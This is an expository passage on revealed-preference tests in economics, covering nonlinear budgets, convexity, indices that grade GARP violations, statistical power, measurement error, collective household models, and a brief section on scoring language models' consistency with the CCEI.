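Forges and Minelli show that a suitable function exists for any bounded budget that includes its frontier, allows some of every good, and lets the consumer discard goods, so an analyst doesn't need a ready-made formula. The function's value at a bundle is the factor by which the whole budget must be scaled to put that bundle on its frontier, minus 1. For the shopper with the quota, this gives max{(5x + 3y)/34, y/7} − 1. The value for one apple and eight loaves is then 1/7, whereas the earlier formula gave 1. GARP depends only on the signs, so the test result is the same with either function, although the multipliers and the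 constructed utility function can differ.

### One data set and three verdicts

Suppose the shopper makes three purchases, with the quota in force only for the first.

| Observation | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Money | Quota | Choice (apples, loaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 34 | 7 loaves | (5, 3) |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 46 | none | (8, 1) |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 46 | none | (1, 8) |

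The next table gives the value of each constraint function at each choice. Negative entries are strict revealed preferences.

| | (5, 3) | (8, 1) | (1, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1, ignoring the quota | 0 | 9 | −5 |
| Observation 1, with the quota | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Observation 2 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Observation 3 | −1 | 7 | 0 |

An analyst who overlooks the quota would conclude that the data violate GARP. In observation 1, (1, 8) would have cost 5 less than the shopper had, so (5, 3) is strictly revealed preferred to (1, 8). In observation 3, (5, 3) would have cost 1 less than the shopper had, so (1, 8) is strictly revealed preferred to (5, 3).

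With the quota, the contradiction disappears. The shopper could not have bought eight loaves in observation 1, so choosing (5, 3) reveals nothing about (1, 8). The only preferences left are for (8, 1) over (5, 3) and for (1, 8) over (5, 3), and these form no cycle. The numbers u = (0, 3, 3) and λ = (3, 1, 1) solve the inequalities, and the formula gives

U(x, y) = min{3 max(5x + 3y − 34, y − 7), 5x + 6y − 43, 6x + 5y − 43}.

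This function gives (5, 3) a utility of 0 and the other two choices a utility of 3, and each choice has the highest utility in its budget.

No monotone utility function can fit these data if it must also be quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Mixing (8, 1) and (1, 8) in the proportions 2 to 5 gives (3, 6). In observation 1 this bundle would have cost 33 and used six of the seven permitted loaves, so it was strictly inside the budget and must be worse than (5, 3). But (8, 1) and (1, 8) are both better than (5, 3), so quasiconcavity would make (3, 6) better too. The function constructed above fits the data by giving (3, 6) a utility of −3.

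Observations 1 and 3 are enough to reach this conclusion. The bundle halfway between (5, 3) and (1, 8) is (3, 5.5), which would have cost 31.5 in observation 1. That midpoint must be worse than (5, 3), even though (1, 8) is better than (5, 3).

### When convexity becomes testable

Preferences are called convex when they can be represented by a quasiconcave utility function. With the quota, we can test convexity separately from utility maximization, because (8, 1) and (1, 8) are both outside the budget in observation 1, while a mixture of them is inside. That cannot happen with a linear budget, because if two bundles each cost more than 34, any mixture of them does too.

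The shape of the budget's complement, the region outside the budget, is therefore what matters. The complement is convex if mixing two infeasible bundles never produces a feasible one. Budgets with quantity discounts have convex complements, even though the budgets themselves are not convex. So do budgets under regressive taxes, which take a smaller share of each extra euro as income rises; *Nonparametric Tests of Maximizing Behavior Subject to Nonlinear Sets* gives these taxes as an application. In *Axioms of Revealed Preference for Nonlinear Choice Sets*, Matzkin (1991) showed that when budgets have convex complements, a strictly concave utility function fits any data that satisfy the strong axiom. Quah and Tang (2026) prove a similar result for GARP in *Revealed Convex Preference*. If the complement of each budget is convex, and remains so when the frontier is added to it, GARP guarantees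 that a strictly increasing convex preference fits the choices. Their result covers infinitely many observations, though the preference may then not be continuous.

An analyst who can design the budgets can test convexity directly. Forges and Minelli suggest letting a consumer take anything contained in either of two bundles, which amounts to a choice between the two if the consumer always wants more. This test can be applied to the earlier shopper, whose utility is apples squared plus loaves squared and whose choices at ordinary prices could not reveal a dislike of variety. Offered up to nine apples and one loaf, or up to six of each, the shopper takes (9, 1), which has a utility of 82, over (6, 6), which has a utility of 72. Offered up to one apple and nine loaves, or up to six of each, the shopper takes (1, 9) for the same reason. The shopper must prefer both choices to (5, 5), which contains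 less of each good than the rejected (6, 6). But (5, 5) is halfway between the two choices, so the shopper's preferences are not convex.

Forges and Minelli prove that choices from all the budgets they allow would completely identify a monotone preference if the analyst saw every bundle the consumer would be willing to choose from each budget. An analyst who saw only one chosen bundle per budget could not distinguish indifference from preference.

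### Tests for convex preferences

Quotas and progressive taxes create convex budgets whose complements are not convex. Satisfying GARP is then not enough to establish convex preferences. When the budget frontier is smooth at the chosen bundle, Forges and Minelli replace it with its tangent line at that bundle. A consumer with a concave utility function would also choose that bundle from the larger budget below the line. The choices therefore satisfy GARP on these linearized budgets exactly when a concave utility function fits the original data.

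In observation 1, the shopper bought only three loaves, so the quota was not binding. The frontier near (5, 3) is the price line, and linearizing the budget there means dropping the quota. The calculation without the quota, which was a mistake when testing utility maximization, is therefore the correct test of concavity. The data fail it, which confirms that no concave utility function fits them.

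Had the shopper bought 2.6 apples and 7 loaves, using up both the money and the quota, the frontier would have had a corner at the chosen bundle. Many straight lines touch the budget there. Cherchye and colleagues deal with this by letting a linear program choose the line. Suppose observation t has several limits, each written as qₜᵢ·x ≤ 1. When these limits define a single convex budget, the test looks for numbers uₜ, positive numbers λₜ and non-negative weights aₜᵢ, one per limit, that satisfy

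- uₛ − uₜ ≤ Σᵢ aₜᵢ qₜᵢ·xₛ − λₜ for every s and t;
- Σᵢ aₜᵢ = λₜ for every t;
- Σᵢ aₜᵢ qₜᵢ·xₜ = λₜ for every t.

The last two conditions allow a positive weight only on limits that the consumer reached. At (5, 3) the shopper had used all the money but only 3/7 of the quota, so the quota's weight must be zero. At (2.6, 7) both weights can be positive. If the quota's weight is positive, the shopper behaves as if a loaf of bread cost more than its price of 3.

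The method extends to budgets made of several convex pieces, with one line for each piece. Each piece must lie on or below its own line, and the chosen bundle must lie on or above all the lines. Cherchye and colleagues point out that such pieces can approximate any nonlinear budget as closely as the analyst likes. Yatchew studied budgets of this form in 1985, but the resulting inequalities multiplied unknowns together, which made them hard to solve. Combining each weight with its multiplier into a single unknown makes the inequalities linear.

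One example is based on the Belgian tax system for a single person who would earn €4,000 a month before tax in full-time work. Tax rates rise from 25% to 50%, but a guaranteed minimum income of €817.26 exceeds what the person would take home from a small amount of work. This makes the budget non-convex, but two convex pieces are enough to describe it.

Assuming convexity can also sharpen the forecast in this example. Suppose a reform replaces two tax brackets with a single rate, and the new straight budget line crosses the old frontier once on each side of the kink between the brackets. The worker's old choice lies outside the two crossings and remains affordable. GARP then rules out new choices between the crossings, since the worker could have improved on them before the reform. If preferences are convex, everything below the extension of the worker's old tax bracket is also worse than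 the old choice, which rules out the entire new budget line beyond the crossing nearer the old choice.

### A test that works with any budget

Quah and Tang test convexity without dividing the budget into pieces. Their test starts with a group of chosen bundles. If preferences are convex, every mixture of these bundles is at least as good as the worst of them. So is any bundle revealed preferred to one of these mixtures, and so are further mixtures that include it. The analyst collects all of these in a set, adding to it until there is nothing left to add. A bundle in the original group can be the worst, or tied for worst, only if it is not strictly revealed preferred to anything in this set. The group has the separating property if at least one of its bundles meets this condition.

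A finite set of choices fits a strictly increasing convex preference exactly when every group of chosen bundles contains at least one that qualifies as worst. Ten choices form 1,023 groups, but the analyst needs to check at most ten. The procedure starts with all the choices, removes every bundle that qualifies as worst, and repeats the check on the rest. The data pass if this removes every bundle, and fail if some remain and none qualifies.

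The quota data fail at the first check. The bundle (5, 3) cannot be the worst because it is strictly preferred to (3, 6), which is a mixture of the other two. Neither (8, 1) nor (1, 8) can be the worst, because each is strictly preferred to (5, 3). Without observation 3, the data pass in two rounds. The first round removes (5, 3), because every mixture of (5, 3) and (8, 1) costs at least 34 at the first prices. The second round removes (8, 1).

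This test and the linear program can disagree when the analyst does not require continuity. Quah and Tang give an example with the choices (0, 3) and (6, 0), where the second is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The straight line between them touches the frontier of the budget from which the consumer chose (0, 3). A convex preference fits these choices, but it cannot be continuous. If it were, a bundle slightly smaller than (6, 0) would still be better than (0, 3), and mixing that bundle with (0, 3) would give bundles strictly inside that budget that are at least as good as (0, 3).

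This is a counterexample to the 2014 theorem of Cherchye and colleagues that any data with a quasiconcave utility function also have a continuous and concave one. It does not contradict an earlier version with the same title, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012), which required the quasiconcave function to be continuous. Dropping continuity makes little practical difference because, as Quah and Tang show, any finite data set that passes their test has a utility function regular enough to guarantee a best choice in every closed and bounded budget.

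Castillo and Freer (2022), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, found that a minority of subjects made choices that fit a utility function but not a concave one. In their experiment, 65 students chose from 20 menus how many pages of an old Peruvian census to type up, for pay that was not proportional to the work. A subject counted as consistent with a hypothesis only if random behaviour could be rejected at the 5% level. By this standard, 77% were consistent with some locally non-satiated utility function, and 82% of those were also consistent with convex preferences. A test that assumed convexity would have misclassified the remaining 18% as failing to maximize utility.

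### Choosing and recording the constraint

Linearizing a budget requires only the prices at the chosen bundle. If the budget is convex, the line encloses bundles that were not feasible, so the linearized test is stricter. Castillo and Freer note that passing it implies passing the test with the true budget, but not the reverse. An analyst should use the true budget to test only whether the consumer maximized some utility function, but can linearize to test whether a concave function fits.

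Linearizing a budget with a quantity discount leaves out bundles that were feasible, which can hide a contradiction. Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend, apples cost 1 each, and loaves cost 2 each for the first two and 1 each after that. The shopper buys eight apples and one loaf, written (8, 1). One apple and six loaves would have cost only 9 with the discount, so (8, 1) is strictly preferred to (1, 6). Later, apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2 with no discount, and the shopper spends 13 on (1, 6) when (8, 1) would have cost 10. These choices violate GARP. But an analyst who knows only that the first loaf cost 2 will calculate that (1, 6) would have cost 13 on the first occasion, and will find no violation. To avoid this mistake, the analyst needs the full price schedule, including prices the shopper never paid.

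If the recorded budgets include bundles that were not feasible, as when an analyst misses a quota, consistent choices may fail the test. A pass remains valid, because correcting the budgets can only remove revealed preferences. If the recorded budgets leave out feasible bundles, as with the missed discount, a failure remains valid but a pass may not. Both rules assume that the chosen bundles lie on both the true and the recorded frontiers. If some recorded budgets are too large and others too small, either result could be wrong.

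A choice strictly inside its own recorded budget fails the test even with no other observations. Cherchye and colleagues explain that the bundle would be strictly revealed preferred to itself. If the analyst had recorded the shopper's money in observation 1 as 40 instead of 34, (5, 3) would have failed this way. Such a failure may come from a wrong income figure or an overlooked limit, so the analyst should check the record before concluding that the shopper wasted money.

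With quotas, whether a choice passes can depend on what counts as an improvement. Suppose the shopper in observation 1 had bought one apple and seven loaves, leaving 8 unspent. Forges and Minelli's theorem allows this choice because no feasible bundle contains more of both goods, and someone who cares only about bread would be content with it. Quah and Tang require more of any single good to be an improvement, so the choice fails their test because the shopper could have bought another apple.

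If the constraint is completely unknown, choices alone cannot test utility maximization, because the analyst can always suppose that nothing better was feasible. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) reverse the problem by assuming that the analyst knows the utility function in each observation but not the constraint. They give inequalities for testing whether one cost function, with a spending limit that can vary between observations, explains the choices. Passing the test does not identify the true cost function, just as passing the original test does not identify the true utility function.

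## Grading a failure and judging a pass

A GARP test is pass or fail, so it doesn't separate small failures from large ones or easy passes from hard ones. Economists grade failures with indices that measure how far the data are from satisfying GARP. They judge passes by working out how often random choices would also have passed.

### Shrinking the budgets

The best-known index is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. It weakens revealed preference by treating the consumer as if they had less to spend. For a number e between 0 and 1, a choice counts as directly revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent, and the preference is strict if it would have cost less than that. The CCEI is the largest e at which the data satisfy GARP with these weaker comparisons.

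In the two-observation data set, the shopper spent 5 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 4. If e is above 0.8, both preferences are still strict and contradict each other. At 0.8 each shrunken budget is exactly 4, so both preferences become ties, which GARP allows. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

The Afriat inequalities change in the same way, to uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − e pₜ·xₜ). *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) proves that these have a solution exactly when the data satisfy the relaxed GARP. When they do, some utility function makes each choice at least as good as anything that costs no more than e times the amount spent. The Pareto gap, which a later section uses for several agents, also measures the slack required for a system of Afriat inequalities to have a solution.

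Varian proposed giving each observation its own e, so that one bad purchase doesn't require shrinking every budget. The analyst looks for the values closest to 1 that satisfy GARP, usually by maximizing their average. In the two-observation data set, shrinking one budget to slightly below 4 is enough. At exactly 4, the first preference would still hold weakly and the second strictly, which violates GARP. The average can therefore get as close as we like to (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9 without reaching it.

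The Houtman–Maks index is the share of observations in the largest subset that satisfies GARP. For the two-observation data set, it is one out of two. Polisson and Quah point out that all three indices summarize the same list of numbers, one e for each observation. The CCEI requires every e to be equal, Varian's index lets them differ, and the Houtman–Maks index allows only 1, which keeps an observation, or 0, which discards it.

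### Pumping money from a consumer

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure a violation by how much a trader could earn from it. With the two-observation data set, the trader buys (1, 2) for 4 at the second prices and sells it to the shopper for 5 at the first prices. The trader also buys (2, 1) for 4 at the first prices and sells it to the shopper for 5 at the second. The profit is 2 and the shopper spent 10, so the money pump index is 2/10. In a longer cycle, each step adds to the profit the difference between what the shopper spent and what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost at the same prices.

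Dean and Martin's (2016) minimum cost index measures the lowest total cost of ignoring enough revealed preferences to break every cycle. The cost of ignoring a preference is the amount the consumer would have saved by buying the other bundle. In the two-observation data set, ignoring either preference costs 1, which is 1/10 of total spending.

The table below compares this data set with two others. In the middle column, prices and budgets are the same, but the shopper spends the whole second budget on apples and buys (2.5, 0). The last column is the three-day cycle of apples, loaves and cheeses from an earlier section, in which the shopper spent 4 each day and the next bundle in the cycle would have cost 3. Higher numbers are better in the first three rows, and lower ones are better in the last two.

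| Index | (1, 2), then (2, 1) | (1, 2), then (2.5, 0) | Three-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Varian's index (average, in the limit) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Houtman–Maks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Money pump | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Minimum cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Only the money pump index differs between the first two columns. At the first prices, (2.5, 0) would have cost 2.5, so the shopper passed up a much larger saving than before. The other indices do not change because they are based on breaking a cycle at its weakest link, which is still the saving of 1 at the second prices. The three-day cycle is the worst of the three by the CCEI but the best by Varian's index, the Houtman–Maks index and the minimum cost index, because one change out of three repairs it.

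Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of supermarket records for 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP, but the typical money pump was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. The pass rate alone therefore makes these households look much less consistent than they were.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Applied papers often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that money is wasted only if the consumer could have achieved the same thing for less. That thing can't be utility in the usual sense, because no utility function fits the choices. Perhaps it is the bundles themselves, which the consumer could have bought for less by swapping the occasions on which they bought them. In the first column of the table, swapping would have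 cost 8 instead of 10, a saving of 20%. In the middle column, which is Echenique's own example rescaled, swapping would have cost 6.5, a saving of 35%, yet the CCEI is still 0.8.

Polisson and Quah interpret the CCEI more carefully. If it is 0.8, there is a well-behaved utility function under which the consumer could not have saved noticeably more than 20% on any single purchase while staying equally well off. Under every well-behaved utility function, the consumer could have saved 20%, or very nearly that, on at least one purchase. The index therefore describes the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function and does not measure total waste. Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's wording. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) instead adds up the possible savings over all purchases and presents this as a version of the CCEI. For the two-observation data set,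 that gives a waste of 1 out of 10.

Because the CCEI depends on the worst cycle, it doesn't measure how often a consumer is inconsistent. Echenique compares two shoppers who each make ten purchases, with prices alternating between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). With every budget scaled to 10, one shopper buys (3, 9) at the first prices and (18, 2) at the second, and keeps switching between these bundles. The other maximizes a single utility function for nine periods and buys (18, 2) only in the tenth. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index separates them, since the analyst can keep nine of the second shopper's purchases but only five of the first's. Varian's average also separates them, at 0.96 for the second shopper and 0.9 for the first.

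Another of Echenique's examples is less convincing. A shopper alternates between two sets of tastes, spending everything on one pair of goods and then everything on another pair. If the shopper splits the money evenly within each pair, the CCEI is about 0.42. If the split is 90 to 10, the CCEI rises to about 0.48. The distance between the two lists of spending shares also rises, from 1 to 1.28, so Echenique concludes that the CCEI can rank a less stable consumer as more rational. But both shoppers move their whole budget from one pair to the other, so they are equally unstable if we measure instability by the share of spending that moves.

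### When the CCEI is 1 but GARP fails

In an earlier example, someone violated GARP by buying (3, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (1, 3) at prices (1, 2). The two bundles cost the same at the first prices, so any e below 1 removes the first preference and breaks the cycle. The CCEI is therefore 1.

In general, the CCEI is 1 exactly when no cycle consists entirely of strict preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a model of approximate utility maximization that is tested by this same condition, so a CCEI of 1 still rules out some behavior. But it doesn't guarantee that a violation is small. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct an example of three purchases, with two ties and one strict preference, where the CCEI is 1 but the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Varian's average also approaches 1 in this example, because a tiny adjustment is enough to break a tie.

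An analyst should check GARP itself before reporting a CCEI of 1 as a pass. Exact ties are unlikely when prices vary continuously, but they are common when an experimenter uses round numbers.

### Which indices are hard to compute

Finding the CCEI requires only repeated GARP checks. The analyst tries e = 0.5, then 0.75 if the data pass or 0.25 if they fail, and so on. Ten checks locate the index to within a thousandth. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, gives a fast algorithm that finds it exactly. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the CCEI remains the most common measure in applied work, and its ease of computation helps explain why.

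Varian's index, the Houtman–Maks index and the minimum cost index are NP-hard to compute, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large data set. They are hard because the best place to break one cycle depends on which other cycles it overlaps. For the Houtman–Maks index, it is hard even to guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true value.

Averaging the money pump index over all of a household's cycles is also hard because there can be so many cycles. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations for each household, which allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. In a comment on the money pump paper, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues proved that the mean and median are computationally hard to find, and suggested using the largest and smallest money pumps instead because a computer can find those quickly.

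Hard problems can still be manageable at the sizes economists encounter. In *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, He and Hu (2026) found a much more compact way to compute the Houtman–Maks index. GARP depends only on whether, at each observation's prices, each other bundle would have cost more than, less than or the same as the one chosen. With n observations, they therefore replace every difference in cost with n/(n + 1) if the other bundle was more expensive, −1/(n + 1) if it was cheaper, and 0 if the two cost the same. The data satisfy GARP exactly when each observation can be given a number φ such that φⱼ − φᵢ is never larger than the entry for bundle j at prices i. For the two-observation data set, both entries are −1/3, so each number would have to be at least 1/3 below the other, which is impossible.

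The values are chosen so that one positive entry outweighs all the negative entries that could appear in the same cycle. Only a cycle that violates GARP then has a negative total, so Afriat's multipliers aren't needed. He and Hu then add a yes-or-no variable for whether to keep each observation, and use a solver to keep as many as possible. The best earlier method, which Demuynck and Rehbeck published in 2023, also needed such a variable for every pair of observations, or about a million for a thousand purchases.

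He and Hu ran both methods for up to an hour on each of 179 simulated data sets. Their method solved 159, and the earlier one solved 101. When the simulated consumers roughly maximized a utility function, their method solved all 119 data sets in an average of 33 seconds. Purely random choices were harder, and neither method finished when there were five goods and at least 500 observations. Because of rounding, the earlier method once returned a set of 487 observations that violated GARP, when the correct answer was 486. The new method also works for the nonlinear budgets in the previous section, since it uses only the signs of the constraint functions.

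### How often random choices pass

An index is hard to interpret unless you know how someone who wasn't maximizing anything would score. In He and Hu's simulations with two goods and 200 budgets, an average of 52% of random purchases were consistent with one another. With only two observations, the Houtman–Maks index can't fall below a half.

Bronars introduced the standard benchmark in 1987, following an idea of Gary Becker's. The analyst calculates the probability that a consumer would violate GARP by choosing at random from each budget's frontier, with every point equally likely. This probability is the test's power against random choice.

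For the two-observation data set, the frontiers are x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5, where x is apples and y is loaves. They cross at (5/3, 5/3). A random choice from the first frontier has between 0 and 2.5 loaves and lies inside the second budget if it has more than 5/3, which happens a third of the time. A random choice from the second frontier also lies inside the first budget a third of the time. Apart from ties, which have probability zero, GARP fails only when both happen, so the probability of a failure is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

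A shopper choosing at random would pass this test eight times out of nine, so a pass is weak evidence. A high CCEI would be equally weak evidence, because on these budgets random choice produces a CCEI above 0.9 about 93% of the time, and the CCEI can never fall below 0.5.

The test has no power when spending rises at fixed prices, as in an earlier example, or more generally whenever each choice exhausts its budget and no two budget frontiers meet. Each smaller budget then lies strictly inside every larger one, so a choice is revealed preferred only to choices from smaller budgets, and no cycle can form. Household surveys can produce such budgets when incomes grow faster than relative prices change. The same argument applies to nonlinear budgets.

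Frontiers that touch without crossing leave very little room for a GARP violation. If the shopper has 6 to spend, apples cost 1 and the price of a loaf falls from 2 to 1, the two frontiers meet only at six apples. Buying three loaves before the price change and six apples after it violates GARP, because the shopper could have bought six apples the first time, and could have bought three loaves the second time with money left over. But a random shopper would buy exactly six apples with probability zero, so the test still has no power against random choice.

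Power also depends on which alternative behaviour the analyst has in mind. On the two crossing budgets above, someone who spends everything on whichever good is more expensive always fails. Someone who tosses a coin for each budget to decide whether to buy only apples or only loaves fails a quarter of the time. The figure of 1/9 applies only to uniform random choice, which is probably rare.

To compare pass rates across tests, Beatty and Crawford (2011) adopted a measure from Reinhard Selten called predictive success:

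Predictive success = share of consumers who pass − share of random choices that pass.

The second term equals 1 minus the power. If 95% of shoppers passed on the two crossing budgets, predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89, or about 0.06. If 60% of shoppers but only 10% of random choices passed a tougher test, predictive success would be 0.5. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that consumers pass about as often as random choices do. Budgets that never meet always score 0, because all choices pass, including random ones.

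### Many goods

Power also tends to fall as goods are added, because violations decline exponentially, as Crawford and Tian proved. In one of their examples, 82% of random choices pass with two goods and about 95% pass with three.

Their explanation starts from the requirement that, at each step of a cycle, the consumer could have afforded the next bundle. But in any cycle, there is at least one step where prices, relative to the budget, were higher on average across goods than when the consumer chose the next bundle. The consumer could have afforded that bundle only if it leaned heavily towards the goods whose prices were relatively low. Random spending often leans that far when there are two goods, but with twenty it is usually spread across many goods, and the price differences average out.

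Crawford and Tian measured the effect using price variation like that in a panel of Denver shoppers. With ten observations, more than 90% of random choices pass once there are nine goods, and more than 95% pass with eleven. More observations do not fully solve the problem, since even with fifty, the share reaches 95% at twenty goods.

Stronger hypotheses restore some power. If preferences are separable, a consumer's ranking of bundles within a group of goods, such as foods, doesn't depend on what they buy outside it. The analyst can then test each group separately as well as all the goods together. With 24 goods and ten observations, almost every random choice passes the ordinary test. Splitting the goods into three groups of eight reduces the share that passes to at most 73%, and splitting them into six groups of four reduces it to at most 7%. However, a consumer who fails may simply not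 have separable preferences.

Careful design can also help in experiments. With twenty goods and 25 budgets, a design that Choi and colleagues used in 2014 lets 60% of random choices pass, compared with 99% for budgets based on the Denver prices. A more elaborate method, which adjusts each new budget so that the previous choice is exactly affordable, did worse. When relative prices change a lot, the adjustment can push the new budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the earlier ones. With ten goods, 97% of random choices pass under this method, compared with 77% without it.

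Real consumers can still fail GARP. In the supermarket records that Echenique, Lee and Shum used, which covered fourteen categories of food, four households in five violated it. Their failures are informative even if passing would not have been. Tests of groups have a further problem with power, because the analyst often doesn't know which member consumed what.

### Errors in the record

A consistent shopper can fail the test if someone records the wrong price or quantity. The indices above measure the size of a violation but don't account for how accurate the data are. A CCEI of 0.98 might be strong evidence of inconsistency in a carefully run experiment but no evidence of it in a survey that asks people to remember last month's groceries.

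Varian proposed a statistical test in 1985 in which the analyst finds the smallest changes to the recorded quantities that would make the data satisfy GARP. If the consumer was maximizing utility, the errors in the recorded quantities must be at least as large as these changes. So the analyst can reject utility maximization if errors that large are implausible.

In the two-observation data set, the repair with the smallest sum of squared changes moves the first purchase from (1, 2) to (0.9, 1.8) and the second from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.2), and then very slightly further. The squared changes add up to 0.1. If recording errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the sum of four squared errors, divided by their variance, exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. The analyst can therefore reject utility maximization at the 5% level if the standard deviation of the errors is below about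 0.10. If it is higher, the violation could be due to recording error.

The drawback is that the analyst has to know how large the errors typically are. Echenique and colleagues use a related test on their supermarket data. They assume that errors in prices are normally distributed, and also that a dollar is worth the same to a household in each period. They could not reject rational behaviour, but they note that their test rejects too rarely, so this is only weak evidence that the households were consistent.

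Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, don't specify the distribution of the measurement errors. They require only a centering condition, which is an assumption about what the errors average out to. For example, they might assume that survey respondents report their total spending correctly on average, even if they misreport individual purchases. Their test uses data on many consumers, whose preferences can differ in any way. It looks for errors that would make every consumer's true data consistent with the model and also satisfy the centering condition across the population. The model fails if even the closest fit misses the condition by more than chance would explain.

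Aguiar and Kashaev first studied households in Spain, testing whether people discount each future period at the same constant rate, so that they have no reason to change their plans later. An exact test that ignores measurement error had given evidence against this model. When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for errors in reported consumption, they could not reject the model for people living alone, but they did reject it for couples. They suggest that combining two people's preferences makes a household look inconsistent over time.

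Aguiar and Kashaev then reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which most subjects had failed the ordinary GARP test. Their test did not reject utility maximization when they assumed that subjects misperceived prices, with errors that averaged zero, but strongly rejected it when they assumed that subjects saw prices correctly and slipped when entering their choices. The conclusion therefore depends on where the mistakes occurred, which the analyst has to judge from knowledge of the experiment. The test also applies to the population as a whole, so it can't identify which subjects were consistent.

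### Scoring language models

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proposes using these indices to evaluate and train large language models. An evaluator gives a model a series of budgets, asks it to divide the money among several goods, and uses 1 − CCEI as a penalty. No one has to label the right answers, because the test compares the model's choices only with each other. Andrews prefers the CCEI to the money pump index because the CCEI varies continuously with the model's choices, which is useful in training.

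The paper proves mathematical results and runs no new experiments on language models. One result addresses the problem of ties. If the evaluator draws prices at random from a continuous range, and the model spends its whole budget and treats each question separately, then with probability one the penalty is zero exactly when the choices satisfy GARP. Another result gives a similar score for choices under uncertainty. That score is perfect exactly when a single set of beliefs and a single concave utility function for money explain all the choices.

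Andrews cites a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments. But these problems involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews suggests that richer tests would be more demanding, since language models can answer far more questions than people can. Crawford and Tian's results imply that the extra questions should be used to add budgets, because adding goods alone would make the test easier to pass.

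The evaluator also has to decide which answers should be consistent with each other. Another study that Andrews cites found that giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test but varying the wording of the questions, so that a model scores lower if its choices change with the phrasing. A perfect score would not show what the model is maximizing, and a model that consistently pursued a harmful objective would get one.

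## Testing a group that shares one budget

The tests so far assume that one person made all the choices. Household budget surveys usually record what a couple bought, but not who used it. Applying GARP to these records treats the couple as a single consumer. In 1988 Pierre-André Chiappori proposed an alternative, the collective model, in which each member has their own utility function and the group always reaches a Pareto optimal outcome. The members can reach that outcome in any way, such as by bargaining, taking turns or following custom.

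If the utility functions are concave, an efficient couple acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Clara and Dan live together. Among all the bundles they can afford, and all the ways of dividing each one, they choose the one with the highest value of

Clara's weight × Clara's utility + Dan's weight × Dan's utility.

Economists interpret these Pareto weights as bargaining power. The weights can change from one observation to the next, for example because Clara gets a raise, but the utility functions stay the same.

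### Fixed and varying weights

If the weights never change, the couple behaves like one consumer. Let a bundle's score be the highest weighted sum of utilities that Clara and Dan could get by dividing it between them. The couple buys the affordable bundle with the highest score. Because the weights are fixed, the score is a single utility function that rationalizes the couple's total purchases, so those purchases must satisfy GARP. The argument also works for goods that Clara and Dan use together.

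When the weights vary, the scores vary too, and the total can violate GARP. Suppose the couple made the purchases in the two-observation data set, buying 1 apple and 2 loaves at prices (1, 2), then 2 apples and 1 loaf at prices (2, 1). Only Clara eats apples and only Dan eats bread, and each one's utility is the logarithm of the quantity they eat, so the couple divides its spending in proportion to the weights. If the weights are 1 for Clara and 4 for Dan, the couple spends 1 on apples and 4 on loaves, which buys (1, 2) at the first prices. If the weights are reversed, it buys (2, 1) at the second prices. Both choices are efficient, but together they violate GARP.

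With equal weights both times, the couple would have bought 2.5 apples and 1.25 loaves the first time, and 1.25 apples and 2.5 loaves the second. Those purchases satisfy GARP.

### Dividing the purchases

An analyst can observe neither the weights nor the utilities. In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) derived tests of the model that need only prices and the household's total purchases. In the simplest case, all goods are private, so each unit benefits only the person who consumes it. In *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behavior*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008) showed that the data then fit the collective model if and only if the analyst can divide every purchase among the members so that each member's part satisfies GARP.

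An efficient couple passes the test because each member gets the best bundle available for the amount spent on them, and so satisfies GARP. Suppose the couple spent 4 on Clara, and she would have preferred a different bundle that cost 4 or less. The couple could have bought it for her without changing Dan's bundle, so their purchase was not efficient.

For the converse, suppose each member's part satisfies GARP. Write xₜᵐ for the part that goes to member m in observation t. Afriat's theorem gives each member a concave utility function Uᵐ, along with a utility number uₜᵐ and a multiplier λₜᵐ for each observation. Let the member's Pareto weight be 1/λₜᵐ. For any alternative bundle zᵐ, the way Afriat's theorem constructs Uᵐ guarantees that

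Uᵐ(zᵐ)/λₜᵐ ≤ uₜᵐ/λₜᵐ + pₜ·(zᵐ − xₜᵐ).

When we add these inequalities across members, the final terms sum to the cost of the alternative purchase minus the cost of the actual one. This difference is at most zero for any purchase the couple could afford, so no affordable alternative has a higher weighted sum than the actual division.

The two-observation data set passes if Clara gets all the apples and Dan gets all the loaves.

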